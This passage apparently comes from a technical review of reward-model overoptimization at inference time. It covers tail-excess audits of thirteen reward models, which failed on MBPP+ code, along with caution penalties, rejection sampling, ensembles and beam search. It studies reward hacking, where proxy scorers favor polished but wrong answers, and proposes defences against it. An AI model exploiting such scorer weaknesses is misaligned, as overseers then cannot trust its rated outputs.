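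Because random sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, they also searched for strings with unusually high Starling scores. The best one was so improbable that using it in 1% of answers would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence, and it would raise the average score by less than 0.03. They did not find the extreme scores at low KL divergence that their theorem requires, though the search covered only a tiny part of all possible strings.

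If errors are light-tailed, something else must explain the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on true reward, but they allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

Yano and colleagues provide more direct evidence of such dependence. They used six open reward models to score a public collection of mathematics and code answers, with 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of problem and language model. For three sets of mathematics answers, they published the average and variance of the scores of right and wrong answers. Right answers had the higher average in all 18 combinations of reward model and answer set, and wrong answers had the larger variance in 16. Both were true in 71% of individual cases. If scores are normally distributed, this pattern eventually makes more samples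 harmful.

However, the scores were often not normal. For one reward model scoring answers from a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, a normal distribution acceptably fit the right answers' scores in only 47% of cases, compared with 81% for a skewed Student's t-distribution. Variance also depends on unusually low scores, which best-of-n sampling cannot select. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, wrong answers had a longer tail on the low side for all six reward models, so their larger variance there may be a poor guide to the top scores.

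The accuracy figures are less alarming than the variances. For the four reward models with full published figures, accuracy over all problems rose with every doubling of n from 32 to 8,192. With Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, it rose from 33.5% to 39.5% overall but fell from 15.7% to 4.9% on the problems that Yano and colleagues classed as cases of reward hacking.

A developer who doesn't know the true rewards sees only the combined distribution of scores for right and wrong answers. In *Best-of-Tails* (2026), Hsu, Lei and Chen select more cautiously when this distribution is heavy-tailed and more boldly when it is light-tailed. But a heavy tail does no harm if the answers in it are right, and the distribution's shape alone doesn't show whether they are.

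Yano and colleagues try to separate right answers from wrong ones without labels. They fit two normal distributions to the scores of a problem's first samples, treat the one with the higher average as the right answers, and stop sampling once n reaches the estimated n*. Treating the higher average as right is a guess, and wrong answers had the higher average score in 11% of cases. At a planned budget of 8,192 samples, the rule reduced the number of samples by 21% to 32% for the four reward models and changed overall accuracy by less than one percentage point.

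## A 2026 audit of thirteen reward models on five tasks

A developer who knows which answers in a pool are right can check directly whether the top-scored answers are better than the rest, without inferring it from the shape of the score distribution. In the experimental half of their paper, Gui and colleagues did this for thirteen reward models on public data. They then tested on held-out prompts whether a limit on n chosen this way improves the results.

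### The pool of answers

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, built the pool as part of a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations, or PPE. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) It covers five tasks that a program can grade: MMLU-Pro, GPQA, the competition problems of MATH, the short Python exercises of MBPP+, and IFEval, which tests whether an answer follows explicit instructions. They made the pool in four steps:

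1. GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and two smaller open models, Gemma-2-9b-it and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each wrote 32 answers to up to 500 prompts per task.
2. A program marked every answer right or wrong, for example by running unit tests on the code.
3. The researchers discarded prompts whose answers were all right or all wrong, and most prompts with fewer than 10% or more than 90% right answers.
4. From the rest they kept about 128 prompts per language model and task, or 2,555 prompts and 81,760 answers in total.

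Selection cannot change the result on a prompt whose answers are all correct or all incorrect. Leaving such prompts out therefore makes the average gains and losses larger than they would be on the full tasks.

On the code task, some models wrote almost the same program 32 times, so Frick and colleagues told them to explain each part of the code in comments, which made the programs longer and more varied.

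LMArena's *Preference Proxy Evaluations* presents these answers partly as a test of a reward model's resistance to reward hacking. In the 2024 paper, the best-of-n curves for MBPP+ already bent downward for many reward models. But the peak of a noisy curve is always at least as high as its end point, so a gap between the two does not prove a decline. Gui and colleagues therefore applied the same confidence-interval test for a decline as in their simulations, with intervals wide enough to account for choosing the peak after seeing the curve.

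### Tail excess

The measure behind the audit is the tail excess, which is the average true reward of the top-scored answers minus that of a random answer. In the PPE data, the top-scored answers are the best four of 32 by proxy reward:

tail excess = average over prompts of [ (right answers among the top 4) / 4 − (right answers among all 32) / 32 ].

If 16 of the 32 answers to a prompt are correct, and three of the top four are correct, the tail excess for that prompt is 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25. On the calibration curve, tail excess is the average height of Q over the top eighth of the ranking minus its average over the whole ranking.

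The top four answers matter most at medium budgets. Best-of-n picks its winner from them 24% of the time at n = 2, 70% at n = 8 and 95% at n = 16. A negative tail excess means a random answer would be better, on average, than one of the top four. A positive value is weaker evidence that selection helps, because the top answer, which best-of-32 always returns, may still be worse than the next three.

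### Six failures, all on code

Thirteen reward models on five tasks give 65 pairs. Tail excess was negative in six of them, and all six were on MBPP+.

| Reward model on MBPP+ | Ranking accuracy | Tail excess | Best n | Loss from the best n to n = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-RM-7B | 0.537 | −0.014 | 2 | 0.059 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.514 | −0.028 | 2 | 0.043 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 0.464 | −0.039 | 1 | 0.045 |
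| Nemotron-340B | 0.477 | −0.068 | 1 | 0.076 |
| InternLM2-7B | 0.452 | −0.114 | 1 | 0.171 |
| Starling-7B | 0.387 | −0.157 | 1 | 0.165 |

Ranking accuracy is the share of answer pairs, one right and one wrong for the same prompt, in which the reward model scores the right answer higher. Eurus-RM-7B accounts for the only confirmed rise and fall among the 65 model-task pairs. Accuracy with this model peaked at two samples and was 5.9 percentage points lower at 32, with an interval from 1.8 to 10.0 points. Starling-7B, InternLM2-7B and Nemotron-340B did harm from the second sample on, which Khalaf and colleagues would call immediate decline.

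Ranking accuracy explains why the best n is 1 for some of these models and 2 for others. Suppose a share p of the answers to a prompt is right, and the reward model ranks a right answer above a wrong one with probability A. Two draws give one right and one wrong answer with probability 2p(1 − p), and two right answers with probability p². The accuracy of best-of-2 is therefore

V(2) = p² + 2p(1 − p)A,

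and the gain over a single draw is

V(2) − V(1) = p(1 − p)(2A − 1).

The gain is negative exactly when the ranking accuracy A is below 0.5. The four models with a ranking accuracy below 0.5 are the four whose best n is 1. On a prompt with half of the answers right, Starling-7B's ranking accuracy of 0.387 would lower the expected share of right answers by 5.7 percentage points at n = 2. Most of these failures therefore occurred because the reward models ordered programs worse than chance, not because an otherwise good ranking had errors at the very top.

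Gui and colleagues call tail failures rare, and they occurred in six of the 65 pairings of reward model and task. But all six were on the one programming task, where nearly half of the thirteen models failed. Nemotron, the largest of the thirteen with 340 billion parameters, was one of the six that failed, so size did not prevent failure.

Good performance on some tasks did not guarantee good performance on others. Frick and colleagues list pairwise accuracies for nine of the thirteen models. Of these, InternLM2-7B was the best at instruction following (0.64), second best on MATH (0.73) and the worst on code (0.44). A developer who chose it for its MATH results and then used it to select programs would have lost accuracy with every increase in n.

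The results also depend on the generating model. On MBPP+, Eurus-RM-7B had a tail excess of +0.130 for programs by Llama-3-8B-Instruct and −0.127 for programs by Claude 3 Haiku. The loss from the peak to n = 32 was 1.1 percentage points for Llama's programs and 17.8 for Haiku's. The other five failing reward models also had a positive tail excess for some generating models and a negative one for others. The figures in the table are averages over four generating models, and a budget that is safe for one may be harmful for another.

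### Polished but wrong programs

Gui and colleagues compared the top-scored wrong programs with other wrong ones. The top-scored programs were about 13% longer and typically had three more lines. They were slightly more likely to be valid Python and to define the requested function. They were also 13 percentage points more likely to come with explanatory text outside the code, and 13 points less likely to contain repeated examples or test statements. Overall, they looked tidier. These are correlations within a single pool of programs, and the researchers do not claim that the features caused the high scores.

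Answer length may contribute to the poor rankings on MBPP+. PPE also includes a naive scorer that prefers longer answers. In pairs with one right and one wrong answer, it picked the right one 48% to 52% of the time on the other four tasks, but only 31% of the time on MBPP+. Longer programs in this pool are much more often wrong, whereas length is almost unrelated to correctness on the other tasks. A reward model with a mild preference for length could therefore rank answers well on those tasks and badly on MBPP+. The request for explanatory comments may have strengthened this pattern, and nobody has repeated the audit on code written without it. The naive scorer had a negative tail excess on all five tasks, so the measure can detect a bad scorer outside programming too.

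### The test with 256 answers per problem

To test budgets larger than PPE's 32 answers per prompt, Gui and colleagues sampled 256 answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for each of 500 MATH problems and each of the 1,319 GSM8K test problems. They scored the answers with four openly available reward models, three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series with 1 to 4 billion parameters and one from the Tulu 3 project with 8 billion.

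When the reward models received the question and answer in the usual way, no curve showed a confirmed decline. On GSM8K, all four models peaked between 12 and 24 samples and then lost 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points by n = 256, but the intervals for these losses included zero. A loss of more than 1.7 points is unlikely for any of them. The result is closer to a plateau than to overoptimization, though more than 200 samples were wasted. On MATH, the strongest of the four was still improving at 256 samples.

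The researchers also scored the answers without the questions. In that test, one of the eight curves fell clearly. The Tulu model's curve on MATH peaked at n = 4 and had dropped 6.0 percentage points by n = 256.

Reward models of this kind read a conversation with the question in the user's turn and the answer in the assistant's turn. The answer-only input removed the question and also moved the answer to the user's turn, where it was the only message. Two other inputs kept the normal format. One replaced the question with "[Question omitted]", and the other paired each answer with the question from a different problem.

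| Reward model | Input | Ranking accuracy | Tail excess, top 1% | Peak n | Loss from the peak to n = 256 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 8B | Question and answer | 0.741 | +0.054 | 64 | 0.005 (−0.012 to 0.022) |
| Tulu 3, 8B | Answer only | 0.581 | −0.031 | 4 | 0.060 (0.032 to 0.088) |
| Tulu 3, 8B | Question masked | 0.698 | +0.049 | 96 | 0.008 (−0.007 to 0.023) |
| Tulu 3, 8B | Question from another problem | 0.613 | +0.023 | 16 | 0.010 (−0.014 to 0.034) |
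| Skywork, 4B | Question and answer | 0.812 | +0.084 | 256 | none |
| Skywork, 4B | Answer only | 0.799 | +0.101 | 256 | none |
| Skywork, 4B | Question masked | 0.792 | +0.089 | 256 | none |
| Skywork, 4B | Question from another problem | 0.639 | +0.005 | 8 | 0.023 (−0.003 to 0.048) |

With the question masked but the answer in its proper place, the Tulu model's curve was almost normal, so the missing question alone does not explain its failure. A wrong question lowered its ranking accuracy considerably and moved the peak to 16 samples, but the loss after the peak was small and unconfirmed. The wrong role is the most obvious remaining explanation. However, none of the four inputs changed the role while keeping the question, so the failure may require both changes.

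The top-scored answers in the failing condition were also unlike the polished programs. They were shorter than the other answers, contained fewer equations and were less likely to box a final answer, so a preference for length cannot be the cause. In best-of-n, a formatting mistake in the input can make a sound reward model harmful after a handful of samples.

The Tulu model's ranking accuracy without questions was about the same on GSM8K (0.569) as on MATH (0.581), but on GSM8K its curve stayed flat after the peak. Ranking accuracy alone would not have distinguished the two cases, although GSM8K's easier problems may leave less room for the curve to fall.

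### The audit as a procedure

Unlike Khalaf and colleagues, Gui and colleagues tested each budget on prompts that had played no part in choosing it. For each pair of task and reward model:

1. Split the prompts into two halves, with the four generating models equally represented in each.
2. On one half, calculate the tail excess from the known right and wrong answers.
3. If it is zero or positive, leave n at 32.
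4. If it is negative, calculate the accuracy of best-of-n on that half for n = 1, 2, 4, 8, 12, 16, 24 and 32, and cap n at the best of these.
5. On the other half, compare the accuracy at the capped n with the accuracy at n = 32.
6. Swap the halves, repeat, and average the two results.

Averaged over all 65 pairs, the cap raised accuracy by 0.85 percentage points over best-of-32, with an interval from 0.19 to 1.68. Nearly all of this came from the six failing pairs, whose average gain was 9.2 points. The researchers chose those six using all the prompts, including the held-out ones, so that average is probably slightly too high. Four of the six individual gains (Starling-7B, InternLM2-7B, Nemotron-340B and Eurus-RM-7B) remained significant after a correction for the number of tests.

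Soft best-of-n, with λ chosen on the same half of the prompts, did almost as well. It gained 0.68 points over all pairs and 9.16 over the six, where the cap gained 9.24. The difference over all pairs was not significant. But soft best-of-n still requires generating all 32 answers, while a cap of 1 or 2 avoids almost all of that computation.

For the four models whose best n is 1, the audit implies that the reward model shouldn't be used for this task. A better reward model would help far more than capping n. Frick and colleagues report the highest accuracy each model reached at any n up to 32. On MBPP+, Starling-7B, InternLM2-7B and Nemotron-340B reached about 0.56, which is the accuracy of a random answer, since all three peak at n = 1. Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B reached 0.82 on the same programs.

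### Ranking accuracy as a competing predictor

The audit splits the data for each of the 65 pairs of reward model and task in half, then calibrates on one half and tests on the other, in both directions, which gives 130 cases. The cap brought a clear gain in nine of them, eight on MBPP+ and one on GPQA. Gui and colleagues compared how well three measures, taken on the calibration half, identified these nine.

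| Measure | Chance of ranking a case that gained above one that did not | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Negative tail excess | 0.983 | 0.825 |
| Low ranking accuracy | 0.972 | 0.747 |
| Spread of the top scores | 0.355 | 0.057 |

Average precision is high only if the nine cases come near the top of the list. A random order would give about 0.07.

Tail excess is slightly ahead of ranking accuracy on both counts, but neither difference is significant. The formula for best-of-2 makes this similarity unsurprising, since both measures will usually show when a reward model orders right and wrong answers worse than chance. They would differ if a model ranked most answers well and failed only at the top, as in Gui and colleagues' simulation, where a proxy that ordered 83% of pairs correctly still declined. The PPE data contain no clear case of this.

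The researchers argue that tail excess is still more useful because it shows which budgets are at risk, is directly connected to V(n) and doesn't change when the scores are rescaled. But ranking accuracy doesn't change under rescaling either, since it also depends only on the order of the scores. Tail excess is connected to V(n), but the labels it requires are also enough to estimate V(n) itself at every n up to 32, so it is mainly a safeguard against lowering n because of a chance dip in the curve.

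The spread of the top scores, which can be computed without labels, did worse than chance. This casts doubt on methods that adjust selection to the shape of the score distribution, though it doesn't test them directly. Gui and colleagues could not include *Best-of-Tails* because the PPE scores lack the normalization it needs.

### The size and age of the evidence

With only nine successes, the interval for the average precision of tail excess is wide, from 0.449 to 0.973. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because the interval is calculated as if the 65 pairs were independent. In fact, every reward model scored the same answers, and eight of the nine successes involve the same 507 programming prompts. Anything unusual about these prompts, such as the link between length and error, would have affected all six failures. A second programming task would be a better test than more reward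 models on MBPP+.

The result also depends somewhat on the choice of the top four. With the top two, the six failures remain and a pair on GPQA also fails. With the top eight, Eurus-RM-7B's tail excess becomes +0.003, and the audit would leave it at n = 32, where it loses 5.9 points. Ties matter less because, although most prompts have some answers with equal scores, all six signs stayed negative across 200 random tie-breaks.

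The thirteen reward models and the four generating models date from 2024 or earlier. The Skywork-Reward-V2 models in the deeper test are from 2025 and showed no confirmed decline. But they scored only mathematics, where the older models had not failed either, so the audit gives no evidence on whether newer reward models are safer for selecting code.

The audit also tests budgets only up to n = 32. Best-of-32 moves only 2.5 nats from the reference model, compared with about 10 in Gao and colleagues' experiment. The other 59 pairs passed within that range, but experiments with another kind of scorer have found large losses by n = 512.

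## Lost accuracy on reasoning problems, and penalties for unfamiliar answers

A year before the gold-reward experiment, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) saw accuracy fall in this way on mathematics problems. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, they introduced the GSM8K problems and trained a second model to rank a language model's attempts at them. Accuracy rose up to about 400 attempts per problem, then started to fall.

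### A verifier trained on right and wrong solutions

The ranking model, which they called a verifier, learns from correct answers instead of human preferences. Cobbe and colleagues trained it in three steps:

1. Train a GPT-3 model briefly on 7,500 problems with written solutions.
2. Have this model write 100 new solutions to each problem, and label each solution right or wrong by its final answer alone.
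3. Train a separate model on these 750,000 labeled solutions to predict the probability that a solution is right.

For a new problem, one model writes 100 solutions and a verifier picks one. When both models had 6 billion parameters, this method did slightly better than a single answer from a GPT-3 model with 175 billion parameters.

The 6-billion-parameter verifier picked a correct solution less often when choosing from more than 400 solutions than when choosing from 400. Cobbe and colleagues attributed the drop to the risk of finding "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier", but they only plot the curve and do not state the size of the drop. In most of their other tests they used 100 solutions, which already gave most of the gain in accuracy. The highest-scoring of 400 solutions falls in the top 1% of the score distribution 98% of the time, and the verifier had seen only about one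 such solution for each training problem.

They also let the highest-ranked solutions vote on the final answer. Accuracy was highest when the top three to five voted out of 100 solutions, and when about the top 30 voted out of 3,200. Voting protects against a single overrated solution, because its wrong answer loses unless other top-ranked solutions agree with it. It doesn't help when many solutions make the same mistake.

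### Three benchmarks with up to 512 samples

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured the loss of accuracy with OASST, a small general-purpose reward model from the OpenAssistant project. They used it to score answers drawn from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with n set to every power of two from 1 to 512. They tested on GSM8K, 500 problems from MATH, and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks that are mostly not mathematical.

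| Benchmark | Best accuracy at any n | Accuracy at n = 512 | Share of the best accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% | 10% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% | 26% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% | 90% |

On GSM8K they also tried two Skywork-Reward-V2 models, with 0.6 and 1 billion parameters. Both curves rose and fell too, and both were worse than OASST's. Gui and colleagues found no confirmed decline on the same benchmark with Skywork models of 1 to 4 billion parameters, but they used a different reference model and may have graded answers differently.

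### The low accuracy on MATH-500

MATH is harder than GSM8K, but 11.5% is a low score for a model that gets 79% on GSM8K. Yu and colleagues do not explain the low score, and the best clue is the answer format. In their published prompt, they ask the model to end with four hash signs and a number. In an appendix, they remark that on easier problems most responses contain the correct answer but some break the format, and that selection can help by filtering these out. The grader evidently rejects correct answers in the wrong format.

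GSM8K answers are all plain numbers, but many MATH answers are fractions or algebraic expressions, and many BIG-Bench Hard answers are letters or words. If Yu and colleagues used the same prompt and grader for all three benchmarks, which they do not state, many correct answers would have counted as wrong. The 1.7% score on BIG-Bench Hard also suggests this, because many of its questions are multiple-choice or yes/no, and guessing would score far higher.

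Other explanations fit less well. Yu and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1.0, which produces more mistakes than a lower temperature, but they used the same temperature on GSM8K. Long solutions may have run into the limit of 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), though the researchers had raised the limit for the harder benchmarks to avoid this.

Accuracy on MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard therefore probably measures both correct reasoning and correct formatting. The fall on MATH-500 amounts to 15 of 500 problems, and some of those answers may have been right but badly formatted. Selecting such answers would still be a failure wherever a program reads them, but it would not show that the reward model picks worse mathematics. The loss on GSM8K is better evidence of that, because the format suits the answers.

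One GSM8K example shows both failures. Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, four times as much as David, and Raymond does half as much as Sarah. The question asks for the difference between Raymond's and David's loads, which is 100 pounds. The answer that OASST ranked first among 1,000 takes half of David's 100 pounds instead of half of Sarah's 400 and arrives at 50. It also omits the final line that the prompt requires.

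### Caution: a penalty for unfamiliar answers

Yu and colleagues' remedy reverses a technique from reinforcement learning called curiosity. A curious agent earns extra reward for reaching situations that a small network predicts badly, because bad predictions are a sign of unfamiliar territory. Caution uses the same prediction error as a penalty, on the assumption that a reward model is least reliable on unfamiliar answers:

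1. Take the reward model and keep its parameters fixed. Its internal features are the numbers that its tenth layer produces when it reads a question and an answer.
2. Have the reference model answer training questions from GSM8K. Nobody needs to label these answers.
3. Train a second network, the predictor, to reproduce the reward model's features for these typical answers.
4. For each new candidate, calculate the squared distance between the predicted and the actual features. This is the penalty.
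5. Rescale rewards and penalties so that both have mean 0 and variance 1, subtract the penalty from the reward, and return the candidate with the highest result.

Calculating the penalty costs about as much as scoring the answer with the reward model.

The formula in the paper is reward − λ × penalty, where λ is the strength of the penalty. In the experiments, however, λ = 1 means that the penalty alone decides. The numbers make sense if the score is

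(1 − λ) × reward − λ × penalty,

so that λ = 0.8 gives the penalty four times the weight of the reward. An unusual answer with a reward of 3 and a penalty of 2 then scores −1.0. An ordinary answer with a reward of 0.5 and a penalty of −0.5 scores 0.5 and wins.

Yu and colleagues varied λ on GSM8K. They also tested random network distillation, an older curiosity method in which the predictor learns to imitate an untrained network with random parameters.

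| Accuracy on GSM8K | λ = 0 (reward model alone) | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.6 | λ = 0.8 | λ = 1 (penalty alone) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caution, best at any n | 78.9% | 79.5% | 80.3% | 81.5% | 82.1% | 81.3% |
| Caution, n = 512 | 71.2% | 72.5% | 76.0% | 80.2% | 81.0% | 79.8% |
| Random network, best at any n | 78.9% | 78.7% | 78.5% | 78.4% | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| Random network, n = 512 | 71.2% | 71.3% | 72.1% | 73.1% | 74.9% | 72.9% |

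At λ = 0.8, the accuracy lost between the best n and n = 512 shrinks from 7.7 percentage points to 1.1. The random network barely helps, so the penalty works only with features that already carry information about the text.

The penalty worked less well when the predictor was more accurate. Predictors that copied the reward model's architecture had a reconstruction error of 0.127, about half that of simpler ones, but accuracy at n = 512 was 78.4% to 80.2% when the penalty used them, compared with 81.3% to 82.2% with the simpler ones. Yu and colleagues suggest that a strong predictor also reproduces the features of unfamiliar answers, so its error no longer distinguishes them from familiar ones.

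### When the penalty beats the reward model

Yu and colleagues trained the predictor only on GSM8K answers but also tested it on the other two benchmarks. Each cell gives the best accuracy at any n, then the accuracy at n = 512.

| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 81.3%, 80.3% | 82.6%, 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 12.3%, 10.1% |
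| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 22.9%, 22.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

Selecting by the penalty alone, which returns the most typical candidate regardless of its score, beat the reward model on all three benchmarks. On the two harder ones, it also beat the reward model and penalty combined. Yu and colleagues conclude that OASST's misleading preferences dominate its scores on problems much harder than those it trained on.

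The gain may also come from answer formatting. The predictor learned from GSM8K answers, which typically end in the required format, so its preference for typical answers is partly a preference for correct formatting. Yu and colleagues describe it in similar terms. In one of their examples, OASST ranked a short, correct and properly formatted answer 976th of 1,000, and the combined score ranked it first. The paper does not report results from a grader that accepts correct answers in any format, which would show how much of the gain comes from better reasoning.

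The paper reports that caution improves accuracy on GSM8K by 4.2% over the reward model's best accuracy and by 15.5% over its final accuracy. Both figures are relative. The first is 3.3 percentage points, which is about what a developer who has already tuned n would gain. The second compares caution at its best n with the reward model at n = 512. With both at n = 512, the difference is 9.6 points. The text also describes caution's accuracy as rising steadily with n, but in the table it falls 1.5 points from its peak.

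### The theory behind caution

Yu and colleagues prove that caution helps in a simplified model. Answers are points in a space with many directions, drawn from a normal distribution, and the true reward depends on only a few of the directions. The learned reward is exactly right about those, but it also responds to others that have nothing to do with quality. The average true reward of the best-of-n winner is then a fixed share of that of the best candidate,

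1/√(1 + ρ²),

where ρ is the spread of the spurious part of the score divided by the spread of the true reward. If the two are equal, best-of-n gets 71% of the achievable true reward at every n. The achievable reward grows roughly as √(2 log n), so the shortfall grows too. With a suitable penalty it stays below a fixed limit, and caution eventually wins.

In this model, the true reward of best-of-n keeps rising with n, as it does with independent normal errors, so the proof does not explain the decline in the experiments. The model also assumes that the predictor learns only from answers that do not vary in the spurious directions. In the experiments, the predictor learned from answers by the reference model, which also generated the candidates.

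Penalizing unfamiliar answers also cannot correct errors on familiar ones. If a reward model overrates a common kind of answer, such as a long one, the predictor will have been trained on many examples of it and the penalty will be small, but a correct solution that uses an unusual method will get a large penalty.

### Limiting drift by rejection sampling

Huang and colleagues had earlier proposed a remedy that needs no extra network. Their method, InferenceTimePessimism, limits how much more likely selection can make any answer than it was under the reference model. It assumes proxy rewards on a bounded scale, here from 0 to 1, and has a setting b that controls how cautious it is:

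1. Draw n answers and score them.
2. Find the cutoff c at which the weights max(0, (score − c)/b) average exactly 1 over the n answers.
3. Go through the answers in random order and accept each with probability equal to its weight divided by (1 − c)/b, the largest weight possible.
4. Return the first accepted answer. If none is accepted, return a fresh random answer.

Suppose four candidates have scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The table shows the chance of returning each one, given that an answer is accepted.

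| b | Cutoff c | Score 0.2 | Score 0.4 | Score 0.6 | Score 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.60 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 0.27 | 0% | 13% | 33% | 53% |
| 1 | −0.50 | 18% | 23% | 28% | 33% |

With a small b, the method is close to best-of-n, and with a large b, it is close to a random choice. These weights maximize the average proxy reward minus b times the χ² divergence from the reference model. Like KL divergence, χ² divergence measures how far the distribution has moved, but it depends on the square of the change in each answer's probability.

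The largest possible weight is about 1/b, so for b = 0.01 no answer becomes more than about 100 times as likely as before. With the proxy that overrated a worthless answer once in 10,000 samples, best-of-n returned such an answer 63% of the time at n = 10,000. Rejection sampling with b = 0.01 returns one at most about 1% of the time, however large n is.

The guarantee concerns the shortfall from a good answer. It depends on the proxy's root-mean-square error ε and on coverage C, which measures how rare good answers are. If the target is any right answer and 20% of the reference model's answers are right, C is 5. Huang and colleagues prove three things:

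- No selection method can guarantee a shortfall below about √C·ε/4 in the worst case.
- Rejection sampling with the best b achieves this rate, up to a constant factor.
- Best-of-n, even with the best n, can fall short by about ε^(2/3), apart from logarithmic factors.

For ε = 0.01, ε^(2/3) is about 0.046, several times larger than ε. For a fixed b, the bound on rejection sampling also holds for every sufficiently large n, but it is only a floor on quality. Huang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the true reward may fall as n grows if it starts above that floor. The best b depends on ε and C, which a developer usually does not know.

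They tested the method with 20,000 answers per problem. On GSM8K with answers by Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, accuracy changed as follows relative to a single answer:

| Reward model | Parameters | Best-of-8,192 | Rejection sampling, best b |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ArmoRM | 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

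The method clearly helped with OASST, the weakest of the four, where best-of-8,192 was worse than a single answer. On GSM8K, MATH and part of MMLU, it had the higher average in eight of twelve comparisons, but many of the differences were not significant. The comparisons also favor the method, because Huang and colleagues chose the best b but did not tune n for best-of-n.

They suspect that right-or-wrong grading explains the small differences. Best-of-n with a well-chosen n is near-optimal if good answers are all about equally hard to reach, as when every right answer counts the same. They expect a larger advantage over best-of-n when quality is a matter of degree, for example when graders judge whole proofs, but they did not test this.

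Yu and colleagues argue that the method is too conservative, ruling out better answers that are only slightly unusual and struggling to beat best-of-n at a well-chosen n. The weights depend only on the proxy reward, so an ordinary answer and a strange one with the same score get the same weight.

Any rule that favors higher scores and uses no other information is a mixture of rules of the form "pick at random from the top x% by score", so its average true reward cannot exceed that of the best such rule. If the calibration curve falls from the start, the best x is 100, which means picking an answer at random. Tuning n or a temperature has the same limitation. A penalty for unfamiliar answers can do better because it changes the order of the candidates.

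Whether best-of-n is suboptimal may also depend on the problem setup. Sriraman and Block (2026) re-examine the question under different assumptions in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*.

### Ensembles of reward models

An older remedy combines several reward models, in the hope that they make different mistakes. In their replication of the gold-reward experiment, Coste and colleagues compared three ways of combining the scores of several reward models:

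- The mean of all scores.
- The lowest score, which they call worst-case optimization.
- The mean minus a penalty for disagreement, which they call uncertainty-weighted optimization.

Suppose five reward models score one answer 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.0, and another 6.0, 1.2, 1.3, 1.1 and 1.4. The second answer has the higher mean, 2.2 to 2.0, because of one extreme score. Ranking by the lowest score puts the first answer ahead, 1.9 to 1.1. Subtracting only 0.1 times the variance of the scores from the mean also puts the first answer ahead.

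With best-of-n, Coste and colleagues saw no overoptimization under either of the two cautious rules. When they averaged the ensemble's scores instead, gold reward eventually fell with 25% of the training labels flipped. An ensemble almost always did better than a single reward model, whichever rule they used. Because these results rely on a gold model, they do not rule out errors that the gold model shares with the ensemble.

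Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested ensembles of reward models both in reinforcement learning and for choosing among sampled answers. They found that optimizing for one reward model often brought no improvement according to another trained on the same data. Ensembles reduced this problem. Those whose members differed only in the random seed of the final training stage beat a single model, and those whose members came from separate pretraining runs, in which a model first learns from general text, did better still. Even the better ensembles left some reward hacking, because all their members made similar errors.

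Averaging leaves such errors because it reduces only the part of the error that is independent across members. If each member's error has a variance of 1, half from a cause common to all members and half independent, averaging five members reduces the variance to 0.5 + 0.5/5 = 0.6, and no number of members can bring it below 0.5. A penalty for disagreement does not help, since the members agree on the shared error. For instance, if the human labelers prefer longer answers, every model trained on their judgments can learn to score them higher. Selecting among many candidates then favors the answers that all members overrate.

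Ensembles also multiply the compute needed for scoring, and pretraining each member separately takes far more. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews versions that need less compute, such as several small output layers on one shared model. It cites a comparison in which ensembles of LoRA adapters, which are small trainable additions to a fixed model, resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of output layers. Members that share most of their parameters probably also share more errors.

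### Adapting caution to each prompt

A fixed level of caution may not suit every prompt, so *Best-of-Tails* adjusts it to the scores of each prompt's candidates. It measures how heavy the tail of these scores is with the Hill estimator, a standard method that divides each of the k highest scores by the next score below them and averages the logarithms of the ratios. For example, if the top four scores are 4, 3, 2 and 1, the estimate with k = 3 is 1.06, which indicates a very heavy tail. The method then sets the strength and form of a penalty based on Tsallis divergence, a family that includes KL divergence and, up to a constant factor, the χ² divergence that Huang and colleagues use.

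Hsu and colleagues report improvements over fixed strategies on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences, across a range of reference and reward models. But the Hill estimator depends on where zero falls on the score scale, which is arbitrary for a reward model. Adding 100 to each score in the example lowers the estimate from 1.06 to 0.02 without changing the ranking. A developer therefore has to fix the scale before the estimate is meaningful, and this choice can change how cautiously the method selects.

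## Beam search that gets worse as it gets wider

Beam search scores partial answers, whereas best-of-n scores only complete ones, so beam search can drop a bad line of reasoning after a step or two. A wider beam explores more lines of reasoning and uses more compute, but in several experiments from 2025 and 2026 accuracy stopped rising or fell as the search grew. The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) calls such a fall "inverse inference scaling".

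### Selection at every step

In a reasoning problem, one step is usually a line or a paragraph of the solution. Beam search with width k works as follows:

1. Have the reference model write several possible first steps.
2. Score each partial solution and keep the k best.
3. Have the reference model write several continuations of each one kept.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the solutions are complete, then return the one with the highest score.

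The scorer is often a process reward model, which rates the individual steps of a solution.

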